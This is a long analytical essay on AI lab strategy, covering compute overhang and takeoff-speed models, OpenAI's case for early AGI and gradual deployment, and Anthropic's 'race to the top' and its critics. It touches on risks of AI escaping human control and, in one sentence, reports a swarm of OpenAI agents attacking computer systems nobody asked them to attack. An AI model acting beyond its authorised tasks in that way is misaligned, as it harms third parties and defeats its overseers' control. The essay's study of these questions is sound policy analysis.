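A pause on training alone could still produce an overhang, because chip makers would keep making chips and labs would have a backlog of experiments to run when the pause ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two simple models of what happens next. In the first, a lab that stops for two years resumes at its old rate, so everything happens two years later and takeoff is no faster. In the second, the lab jumps back to the curve it would have been on, so the pause delays progress very little and squeezes it into less time. AI Impacts thinks the outcome would fall somewhere between the two but does not know where.

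Even if progress does rebound after a pause, the rebound need not be more dangerous than steady progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab whose computing power keeps growing while it pauses, so that it passes later milestones faster once it resumes. A faster lab also spends less time at each dangerous level. If it moves twice as fast and the risk per month doubles, the total risk stays the same, because the lab is exposed for half as long. If the risk per month quadruples, the total doubles. The overhang worry is therefore justified only if the risk per month rises more than in proportion to speed. It may well do so, since regulators and safety researchers cannot double their pace on demand, but anyone who warns of an overhang has to argue that it does.

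### The fuller defence

Altman made this argument in a single sentence, and sympathetic readers on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, have developed it more carefully. They concede that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be even better, because people would have more years to prepare. But they doubt that this combination is possible, because the longer the world waits, the more hardware accumulates and the more developers would have to agree to slow down.

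In 2023 the frontier labs were few and Western, and most of them at least acknowledged that AI might be catastrophic. Their successors might be more numerous, less cautious and spread across rival countries. According to this argument, if AGI will require a coordinated slowdown, it should arrive while the current labs are still in the lead.

The defence also requires a continuous takeoff, one without sudden jumps, so that researchers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Today's models are presumably too weak to be dangerous, and they can already help people check the work of slightly stronger ones. A large jump would disrupt this process because nobody would know whether the old safety methods still worked on the new system.

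The argument also depends on how much a year before AGI is worth compared with a year during takeoff. Suppose that if no one hurries, AGI arrives in ten years and takeoff lasts one year, but a determined lab could build AGI in four years and make takeoff last three. Hurrying would give up six years of preparation for two more years of takeoff, which is worthwhile only if a year during takeoff is worth more than three years beforehand.

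Building AGI early could be worthwhile because safety researchers would be working on the systems that matter instead of guessing about them, and because governments tend to regulate what they can already see. But some safety work has to be done in sequence and can't be compressed into the final years, however good the models are. According to the essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an opponent of pausing needs to show both that most progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, will come from studying models that are close to superhuman, and that the rebound after a pause will be so fast that researchers end up behind where they would have been without one.

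A lab can make AGI come sooner, but it has much less influence over takeoff speed, which depends mainly on the technology. So in the example, losing the six years is fairly certain, but the two extra years may not materialize. The defenders list other ways the plan could fail: alignment might be too hard for AI assistants to help with, the present labs might be no more careful than later ones, or they might fail to agree on a slowdown when the danger became clear.

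The claim about coordination is the weakest part of the argument. Waiting may well bring more developers into the field, but a spectacular early success may do so too. One commenter on *Planning for AGI and beyond* was willing to believe that short timelines could help coordination if the labs were really trying to coordinate, but thought that ChatGPT had shortened timelines and made coordination worse. Developers also have fewer alarming results to agree about early on.

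*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives the argument better support. It models a leading developer and a follower who both pause while computing power keeps growing. At the start, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, and after two years of compliance it would need fewer than six. The overhang thus makes breaking the agreement more rewarding over time, which limits how long the agreement can last. But in the same model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both developers race and 6.7% if both keep to a two-year pause. Those percentages depend on assumed hazard levels, so they are not forecasts, but they illustrate how someone can believe in overhangs and still favour a pause.

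### Easier AGI, faster takeoff

Altman treats timelines and takeoff speed as linked in his two-by-two, and Davidson built a model that can test the link. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff from the point at which AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point at which it could automate all of them. This is an earlier period than the one Altman had in mind, since it ends roughly where AGI begins. Davidson guessed that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year unless people chose to go slower.

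The model uses "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the software running on it. Davidson's best guess was that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the 20% system, though he thought anything from ten to a hundred million times was plausible. He then simulated how quickly developers would achieve that increase through better chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets, with AI doing a growing share of the research. The median run took about three years. A tenth of the runs took less than ten months, and another tenth more than twelve years.

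The easier AGI is to build, the faster takeoff tends to be. If AGI is not far beyond today's systems, the distance from the 20% system to AGI can't be large either. Developers would also cover that distance faster, because they could use more of the chips that already exist. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the largest training run could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 just by taking a larger share of the world's computing power. He expected that factor to fall to between 10 and 100 by 2030. By this measure, AGI in 2025 would have come with a much larger overhang than AGI in 2035.

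In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson put the probability of a takeoff of less than a year at about 25%, using his usual estimate of how hard AGI is. If AGI needed a hundred-thousandth as much computing power, the probability rose to about 40%. News that AGI is close should therefore make people more worried about a fast takeoff, which is the opposite of what the quadrant suggests.

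OpenAI could fairly reply that labs can't choose how hard AGI is to build, but they can choose how much to spend now, and heavy spending now leaves less room to increase spending later. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, distinguishes two phases. In the "ramp-up" phase, training runs grow both because chips improve and because companies become willing to pay more. In the "ramped up" phase, the leading developer already spends as much as it is willing to, and only cheaper hardware allows much further growth. Takeoff should be slower in the later phase, because nobody can speed it up just by spending more. But that is a reason to want AGI to arrive after spending has reached its limit. It supports spending heavily first and then hoping that AGI takes a while, which is hard to reconcile with wanting short timelines.

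In the same model, a slower takeoff also makes AGI arrive earlier. With the difficulty of AGI held fixed, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years, because in a slow takeoff useful AI appears long before AGI and speeds up the research. This doesn't support Altman's argument, which needs early AGI to make takeoff slow.

Algorithms and data can create an overhang, as idle chips can. In Davidson's model, an algorithm that uses chips twice as efficiently has the same effect as twice as many chips, and it works on every suitable chip in the world as soon as somebody installs it. This is one argument for doing more research now, which would leave fewer easy improvements for a future AI to make. But the research also leads companies to build data centres, which gives each new algorithm more hardware to run on. Books, recordings and scientific results also keep accumulating whether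 or not anyone trains on them, and a method that learned much more from each example could draw on all of them at once.

Some overhang is unavoidable no matter when AGI is built, because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. In an example that Scott Alexander quotes in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a lab trains an AGI over four months and then uses a tenth of the same computers to run 100 million copies of it as software researchers.

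### Alexander's oil company

Alexander warned in 2015 that OpenAI's openness could help the least careful developer. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander (2023) compared OpenAI's statement to an imagined one from ExxonMobil on climate change. In it, the company says it has listened to the leading environmentalists and promises to do everything they recommend once climate change becomes a real threat. Until then, it will keep selling oil. OpenAI had also consulted its critics, and Altman thanked Christiano and Soares in his acknowledgements for reviewing drafts.

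Alexander admitted that the comparison is inexact, because every ton of carbon does some harm, whereas a chatbot may do none until AI crosses some threshold. But he thought that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning that they shorten the time left before superintelligence. In about a year, the date for superintelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from 2043 to 2031. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, but if they were right, alignment researchers now had eight years instead of twenty.

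He also pointed out that the case for gradual deployment didn't support what OpenAI was doing. A company that wanted society to adjust would release one system, then wait until people had adapted to it and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4. He wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these.

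OpenAI's defenders can answer the oil comparison by pointing out that safety researchers need AI models to study, whereas selling oil teaches nobody how to stop global warming. Pachocki gives two examples of safety methods that came out of work on capabilities: training models on human feedback, and monitoring the written reasoning that newer models produce before they answer. Alexander himself spoke to a researcher who thought the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

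The same researcher no longer believed it, however, and others told Alexander they already had as much work as they could handle with existing models. The argument is a good defence of building the first large language models, but a weaker defence of building each new model before anyone has understood the previous one.

Alexander then tried to reconstruct what OpenAI might be thinking. Besides the argument from computing power, he described a plan to stay ahead now and use the lead to work on safety later, and a "fire alarm" argument. In that argument, an AI will sooner or later do something frightening enough, perhaps killing a few people, to provoke a serious response. It would be much better if that happened five years before uncontrollable superintelligence arrives than five months before, and moving faster now might lengthen the interval.

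All of these plans give up a lot of time now for a little more time later, and Alexander doubted that the later time would come. Rivals had matched OpenAI's language models within months, so he saw no commanding lead. The plans also require labs to behave responsibly when the stakes are highest and the products most lucrative, and governments to respond sensibly to a crisis. If any of them fails to, the time is lost with no benefit. He still welcomed OpenAI's statement, and wanted the company to turn its promises into specific commitments that outsiders could check.

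### Continuous but not slow

By early 2025 Altman had become less confident about the slow takeoff that the strategy relied on. Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA* quotes him telling users that a fast takeoff was "more plausible than I thought a couple of years ago".

In its official account that year, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote that it used to see AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In 2023, Altman had already called the first AGI a point along a continuum. If AGI were a sudden event, OpenAI reasoned, developers could only rehearse for it by treating present systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI had done in 2019 when it at first withheld GPT-2. If progress is continuous, it argued, developers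 learn to make the next system safe by releasing the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this history. According to The Decoder, he said that the staged release of GPT-2 already followed the approach of gradual deployment. If he is right, OpenAI was both cautious and gradual with GPT-2, and believing that AI progress is continuous is no reason to be less cautious.

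Continuity also doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. Alexander compares progress in Davidson's model to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the one a millimetre away. Even assuming no sudden jumps, Davidson put the probability of a takeoff of less than a year at about 15%.

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by a single author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this complaint about OpenAI directly. OpenAI expected the world to become more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. The response calls it doublespeak to describe such a change as gradual and manageable. This is slightly unfair, because OpenAI predicted when the transformation would start, not how long it would last. But the main point holds, because the 2023 argument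 was about having time to deal with the change, and people can see a change coming without having that time.

*The Gentle Singularity*, a 2025 essay on Altman's blog, has the same ambiguity. "The takeoff has started", he wrote, and scientists were already two or three times more productive with AI. He called the use of AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He argued that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve", and that people will adapt to it as they have before. He also considered what would happen if AI could do a decade of research in a year, or in a month. Progress that fast could still be smooth, but at a decade per month, centuries of research would be done in the two years a government might take to pass a law.

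By November 2025, OpenAI was describing two schools of thought without choosing between them. On the first view, AI might spread like the printing press or the internet, giving people and ordinary policy time to adjust. On the second, superintelligence might develop at a speed humanity has never seen, and OpenAI doubted that typical regulation could do much in that case. The benefits Altman promised in 2023 from a gradual transition apply mostly if the first view is right.

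In the same post, OpenAI called the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it "immense". Three years after ChatGPT's release, most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. By OpenAI's own account, gradual deployment had not kept people's understanding close to what the systems could do, as it was supposed to.

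## Anthropic's case for careful developers at the frontier

Anthropic's founders had built much of the technology that OpenAI was using in the race. In 2019 several of them worked out "scaling laws", which let developers predict how much a model will improve if they make it larger and train it on more data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Anthropic described this work in *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, a month after Altman's case for building AGI early. The essay also explained why people who feared the technology should go on building it.

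### Why the founders left OpenAI

Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that a group inside OpenAI believed two things more strongly than most of their colleagues. They thought models would keep improving almost indefinitely as companies put more computing power into them. They also thought that scaling alone would not give a model good values, so somebody had to work on that separately. The group's members trusted one another and left to start a company around both ideas. Amodei has denied that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He told Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust.

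These beliefs explain why the group left, but not why it founded a competitor rather than a research institute. Part of the reason is that the founders had made a similar bet before. According to a footnote in *Core views*, one motive for the work that led to GPT-3 was to build AIs that could read and write, which would be easier to train to engage with human values. GPT-3 gave safety researchers a model to work with, but it also showed every competitor what a large language model could do.

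Anthropic also expected AI to advance quickly. It reported that the computing power used for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and guessed that it would increase a thousandfold over the next five years. From this it inferred a better than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. It wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for the future it expected.

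### Research on frontier models

In 2023 Anthropic mainly argued that nobody could study the most serious dangers from far behind the frontier. It gave two further reasons for working at the frontier, which get less attention. The first was that researchers needed to see how a safety method changes as models grow, because the models they most wanted to protect people from did not exist yet. The second was that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models were likely to produce convincing evidence. Anthropic thought renting access to another company's model would not be enough, since its researchers needed to retrain models and examine their internal workings.

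The value of this research depends on how hard the safety problem is. If it is easy, existing methods are nearly sufficient, and by Anthropic's own account not much depends on what the company does. If it is practically impossible, Anthropic's role is to gather the evidence and warn the world's institutions, so that they can stop anyone, including Anthropic, from building dangerous AI. The research matters most between these extremes, where a catastrophe is plausible but enough work could avert it. Anthropic warned that signs of the worst case might be sudden and hard to spot, and said it should act as though it might be in that case until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

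One objection is that much safety research doesn't need a frontier lab, as some of Anthropic's own work shows. Before the company existed, some of its staff had found understandable "circuits" inside vision models. They then extended the approach to small language models and found a mechanism that seems to explain much of these models' ability to learn from the text in their prompts. Anthropic also planned to study traits such as deception by deliberately training them into models too small to do harm, and said it would not do this with models capable of serious harm.

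Karnofsky does not think that safety researchers have to work at Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he said that several other organisations were doing amazing work. He valued being inside a lab for the chance to take a half-formed idea, find the many ways it breaks, and fix them until the result is cheap enough for any company to use. Outsiders can't easily do this work. It requires customers and fairly advanced models, but the second or third best company has those too.

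Outsiders may also get better access than they had in 2021. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. If every lab did this, researchers could study the most advanced systems without founding another competitor. Anthropic's founders had no such offer when they left OpenAI, so the prospect of outside access is a better objection to starting another safety-focused lab now than to their decision to start Anthropic.

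In the same essay, Amodei wrote that it had made little sense to slow AI down in 2023. He thought studying the alignment of that year's models was like trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas current models offer almost endless insight. This is in tension with *Core views*, which in 2023 justified building frontier models by the need to study them. The founders can reply that a lab has to reach the frontier before the informative models arrive, because getting there takes time. That is reasonable, but it means the harm from extra competition came early, while most of the research benefit came years later, if at all.

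Some methods Anthropic worked on have spread to its rivals. Karnofsky named training on human feedback, character training and Constitutional AI, in which a model helps supervise its own training by following written principles. But OpenAI and DeepMind researchers were training AI on human feedback before Anthropic existed, and Anthropic has said that Constitutional AI would not have been possible without that earlier work. Karnofsky also acknowledged a dispute about whether these methods make AI safer or only more useful. Fortune pointed out in a profile of Amodei that businesses care about many of the same problems as Anthropic's safety researchers, such as getting a model to follow instructions. Rivals therefore had commercial reasons to develop or copy such methods.

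### The race to the top

Anthropic said little in *Core views* about how its rivals would respond to it. In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, his notes on the essay, Matuschak asked why other labs would heed published safety work at all. He also complained that Anthropic did not discuss the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who he thought would all face enormous pressure to go faster.

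Anthropic answers the first complaint with the "race to the top", which turns some of those incentives to its advantage. Amodei (2026) stressed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he meant getting rivals to copy good practices, not rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei gave the example of hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, he wrote, and many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he reported, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

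This is a plausible account of how a practice might spread, but it is weak evidence. Amodei did not name a practice or a company in this example, and the companies' interest may not have led them to change anything. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that candidates for jobs at Anthropic have to seem a good cultural fit, so they have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not those practices drew them there. If they repeat this explanation elsewhere, he argued, rivals will overestimate how much the practices matter to recruits. He thought the effects were usually good anyway.

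Recruitment also helps Anthropic bear the "safety tax", the field's term for the money, staff time or performance that a developer gives up for safety measures. Karnofsky argued that many of Anthropic's best people are there because they want to make these sacrifices. If they are better than the people its rivals can hire, Anthropic can assign some of them to safety and still keep up. He had not been sure that a company could do both, but said in 2025 that things had gone better than he expected, though this might not last.

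The best-documented case of copying is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023. It set out which safeguards Anthropic's models would need at given levels of capability. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with getting both companies to do so, although he strongly criticized its later changes to its own policy. Even xAI has a framework of this kind, as Karnofsky noted in an interview recorded soon after its model Grok started identifying as Hitler.

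Anthropic had help in bringing this about. Karnofsky said he developed the idea in 2023 with Christiano and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, because they sensed that companies wanted to be seen as responsible. Governments were also pressing for such frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them. But METR had no frontier models and needed a company to adopt the idea first. OpenAI's framework came only three months after Anthropic's, so Anthropic's example probably mattered.

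The most convincing example of the race to the top comes from 2023, when Anthropic was near the frontier but not leading it. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest public model that year, and few people would have named Claude as a serious rival to it.

The example also shows that a rival may need to copy very little. Publishing a framework takes little effort, and each company decides what to put in it. Karnofsky admitted that some companies had made commitments they would not keep. He compared his approach to a campaign in which animal welfare groups got food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. The companies agreed quickly once a few activists turned up, and they kept perhaps half or more of their pledges. He said the campaign worked because some measures helped the animals without costing the companies much.

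AI safety has measures like that too. Anthropic put a lot of effort into building Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that make it harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. Karnofsky hoped Anthropic could make such tools cheap enough for other companies to adopt. In a fast takeoff, though, the most important step would be to stop or slow down, which would cost a company more than any other step. Competition for engineers is unlikely to lead other companies to do the same.

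### Influence on policy

Anthropic can try to get governments to require safety measures that companies would not adopt under competition alone. Karnofsky thinks nobody can reduce the risk from AI to a low level without government policy, and he wanted scaling policies to serve as prototypes for regulation. To some extent they have. Mowshowitz noted that SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York wrote the idea of a safety framework into law. This is better evidence of influence than voluntary copying, because a law also binds companies that would rather not take part.

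More recently, Amodei has pointed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026 that recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised on its own. The accord came after Anthropic's promise, but that doesn't prove the promise led to it. In his November essay, Amodei proposed writing into law embedded evaluators, risk assessments, outside testing, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier.

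A company has some advantages over a nonprofit in this work. Karnofsky said that politicians want to know how a rule would affect businesses and the economy, and that a company already following the rule can tell them. But a company lacks a nonprofit's neutrality. Amodei complains that when Anthropic warns about AI, people accuse it of hype, "doomerism" or trying to capture its regulators.

None of this requires the best model in the world, but warning people about a new danger may. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally revealed a draft announcement of a new model, later known as Mythos. According to Fortune (2026), the draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of similar ones. Anthropic planned to start with a small group of users and share what it learned to help cyber defenders prepare. A lab in second place could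 have given the same warning only after another developer had such a model.

In *Dario's weird race to the top*, the computer scientist David Bau (2026) concluded from this that the race to the top was working, "at least so far". The danger had appeared in Anthropic's own lab, and the company noticed because it had been looking. Bau praised Anthropic for holding back when it could have made a great deal of money. He expected investors and the national security establishment to press for a quick end to the pause.

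How much credit Anthropic deserves depends on how soon somebody else would have built such a model. If a less careful lab would have done so a month later, Anthropic gave defenders an extra month. But if Anthropic's own progress brought the danger forward by a year, it warned defenders about a problem they would otherwise have faced later.

### From holding back to leading

Anthropic's stance on pushing capabilities has changed considerably since its early years. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun releasing Claude, and explained in *Core views* that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

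The explanation suggests that Anthropic did not want to be the first to show the world a new level of capability, but it made no promise about this in *Core views*. It kept most of its capability research unpublished and aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities, but it did not want to fall far behind by being cautious. This approach left room for it to stay close to the leaders or become one.

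The following month, TechCrunch obtained a much bolder pitch to investors, in which Anthropic sought $5 billion over two years. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), the company planned to spend $1 billion over eighteen months on "Claude-Next", a model intended to be ten times more powerful than any that then existed. In a passage critics have quoted ever since, Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

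The deck gives a reason for leading that is missing from *Core views*. If the race would be settled by 2026, a careful lab that was still slightly behind by then might never catch up. The two documents are consistent if Anthropic meant to keep level with OpenAI and Google while all three left newcomers behind. But "anyone" is an odd word for newcomers alone, and a company asking for $5 billion has an incentive to tell investors that it could win outright.

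The prediction does not look right so far, because in November 2026 Amodei still wrote of a world with "a sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI. But a company that believed the prediction in 2023 had a strong reason to hurry.

Anthropic had once waited for competitors to catch up before it released a model, but it later claimed the lead in public. When it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said that the largest version outperformed its peers on most common tests. In May 2025 it called Claude Opus 4 "the world's best coding model", as Fortune (2025) reported. The leaked draft of March 2026 went further and described how large Anthropic's lead was.

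Some of this probably follows from the original argument. Safety research on frontier models requires frontier models, which cost a billion dollars or more, and investors and customers provide that money for a competitive product. A lab that wants to stay close to the frontier also can't choose its exact position, because it doesn't know what its rivals will release next month. But these pressures were foreseeable in 2021, and a founder who accepts them has to count their effects among the downsides of entering.

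In 2023 Anthropic had given the need for research as a reason to come near the frontier. When it loosened its scaling policy in February 2026, it also used that need as a reason not to stop alone. It argued that if it slowed down to add safeguards while others did not, it would fall behind and lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit", as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* quotes the policy.

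Anthropic soon began to ask for a way for labs to stop together. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and promised to work on ways for labs to verify that others had done so. Amodei went further in September and wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He had concluded that AI was now speeding up its own development, and he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

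The AI researcher Jeremy Howard thought Anthropic could act on this concern by itself. In a June post that Willison (2026) reprinted, he proposed that the lab with the best model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. He wrote that Anthropic was doing the reverse by using its best model for such research and trying to stop others from doing the same. A rival with access to the best model could use it to build a better one, so the frontier could still advance under Howard's rule, though he claimed that by definition it would not. But he was right that when the leading lab uses its best model to build the next, it advances the frontier and extends its own lead.

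### Is it worth being first?

Amodei accepted part of this criticism in November 2026. He wrote that there was "a real tension" in Anthropic's strategy, because the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward more forcefully, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he added that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. He believed that Anthropic's six-year record validated the strategy as a whole, despite many mistakes, and mentioned times when the company had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead.

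The footnote matters because, if the race to the top works from second place, Anthropic can justify leading only by the additional good that comes from being first. Suppose a lab in second place can get three of its four rivals to adopt a practice, and a lab in first place can get all four. Leading then adds one rival, and that gain has to outweigh the harm from speeding up the field. If the fourth rival is the most reckless one, the gain may be large. Amodei did not estimate the gain or the harm.

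Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run a "race to the top" on safety, and that it draws other companies into both races. This might be worthwhile if the best safety practices were good enough to make superintelligence safe, but he considers them woefully inadequate. Amodei, by contrast, believes careful developers can make the risks very small. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic's position in the race comes from an older one about how hard the safety problem is.

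The later slogan about not ceding ground to less safety-focused developers obscures whether Anthropic took the place of such developers or added another competitor to the race. The slogan implies that the frontier has a fixed number of places, but OpenAI and Google stayed when Anthropic arrived, and xAI joined afterwards. Anthropic may have drawn staff and investment away from less careful companies, and it took their place only to that extent.

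### Two defenders with reservations

Karnofsky, who has defended Anthropic at length, works there and is married to its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, and he told Wiblin that he was "not exactly a neutral party". He also said that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible.

He argues first that if Anthropic withdrew, its competitors would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. If everyone who shares his fears left the AI companies, he thinks progress would slow slightly, because fewer talented people would be working on capabilities, but other companies would take the investment and much of the staff. He would welcome the slowdown itself but thinks the overall effect would be bad. This defence concedes that people like him speed AI up, and it depends on that effect being small.

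Wiblin asked what good it would do for Anthropic and a few imitators to be careful if the most reckless company decided the outcome. For example, terrorists who wanted help with a biological weapon could choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Karnofsky replied that the side with most of the resources usually wins. Criminals ignore rules that bind the police, yet most societies keep order. He argued that if the companies with the best models take reasonable precautions, their AIs can detect and counter dangerous AIs elsewhere.

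The reply is more convincing for an AI that tries to seize power gradually than for a weapon that only has to work once. It also assumes that the reckless companies are behind, and Karnofsky said that if they aren't, "then we do have a problem". A company can spread good practices from second place, but this part of his defence depends on careful companies holding the lead, at least as a group.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, and later co-wrote its constitution. His defence is the more ambivalent of the two. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he gave a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's entire future, and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such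 a risk. He did not think that Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

He still judged, with less confidence than he would have liked, that in expectation Anthropic's benefits outweighed the harm it did by intensifying the race and shortening timelines. A frontier company can study frightening behaviour in its own models, share the evidence, set an example for the industry and support regulation, and he thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things. He felt worse about the current field when he imagined it without Anthropic.

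Carlsmith warned that this thought experiment can be misleading, because one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be arguing for caution inside OpenAI or Google, and others might be working for governments or nonprofits. Anthropic may have attracted so many safety-minded people that other institutions have too few. He counted this among the reasons to think the company might do harm on balance, but he still joined it.

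He also had a financial interest. When a reader of his post asked why he would accept Anthropic shares, he agreed that they created a real conflict of interest, since a decision in favour of safety might cost him a lot of money. He planned to accept them for now, partly to donate some of the proceeds, and to keep thinking about whether to give them up.

Most damagingly, he was wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on the company doing good things at a significant cost to its commercial success. Such a case can then count on inexpensive measures, which also spread most easily, but not on the sacrifices that would matter most near the end.

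Carlsmith did not think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justified the risk of developing it, given how little anyone yet knows about doing so safely. The only viable justification he saw was that somebody else might build it anyway, and he would have preferred a global agreement not to build it. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wrote that he wished he were more confident that it would.

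## The charge that these beliefs rationalise racing

Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite his doubts. In the late summer of 2026, two researchers with similar doubts left. Both thought the company's fears about AI were real and had come to suspect that those fears were helping it to race. That November, a mix of scientists, campaigners and technology founders were harsher, accusing Anthropic of using safety as a brand.

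People often conflate three accusations. The first is that the founding beliefs are branding, which the labs hold only as far as they sell. The second is that they are motivated reasoning, which the labs do believe, but partly because it allows ambitious people to do what they already wanted to do. The third is that even a sincere and well-reasoned belief can do harm if labs that expect a race bring one about. An answer to one accusation may not answer the others. Proof that Amodei fears extinction would show that he isn't pretending, but it wouldn't show that his company has slowed the race.

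Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, because it has made the strongest claims about its own motives. Critics first targeted OpenAI.

### Safety as branding

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026 as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, says the company warns that AI which improves itself might put too much power in too few hands or escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suited it.

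The statement's signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a former prime minister of Nepal. Soares, who thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, signed it, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who became known as Beff Jezos for arguing that AI development should go faster. This range makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction. But people who disagree this much can only sign a narrow statement, and they could not have agreed on what Anthropic should have done instead. A few also have commercial reasons to dislike the company. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI firm.

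Two signatories lead the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, wrote that Anthropic's leaders "wear two faces". In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he contrasts their public warnings with their boasts to investors that self-improvement is a competitive advantage. The institute adds that the leaked investor deck of 2023 promised an algorithm for "AI self-teaching" and that, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, Claude now writes more than 90% of its own code.

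The contrast is real, but "two faces" suggests concealment, and Anthropic itself published much of this evidence. The company has told the public both that self-improving AI may be uncontrollable and that it is building towards such AI. *Core views* described AI speeding up AI research in the same spring as the deck.

A better version of the branding charge doesn't require anyone to lie. A reputation for safety attracts recruits and customers and earns officials' trust, whatever the founders privately believe. If that reputation outlasts the promises it was built on, the company can drop the promises and still keep most of these benefits.

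The best evidence for this version of the charge came from a draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, recalled that Anthropic had long justified being at the frontier partly by the influence it would gain in Washington, which it could use to press for strong rules. In October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim found the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing proposal, and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model even harder. To him, it read like business interests winning out over safety.

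Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out newer ideas, such as pacing. He agreed that parts of it needed work and pointed out that some members of Congress would support a bill only if it limited what states could do. Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but was not persuaded. He thought the proposed court procedure for blocking a model put the company's business first. Still, a weak draft bill is ambiguous evidence of motive, because people who sincerely want a law also make concessions to get one.

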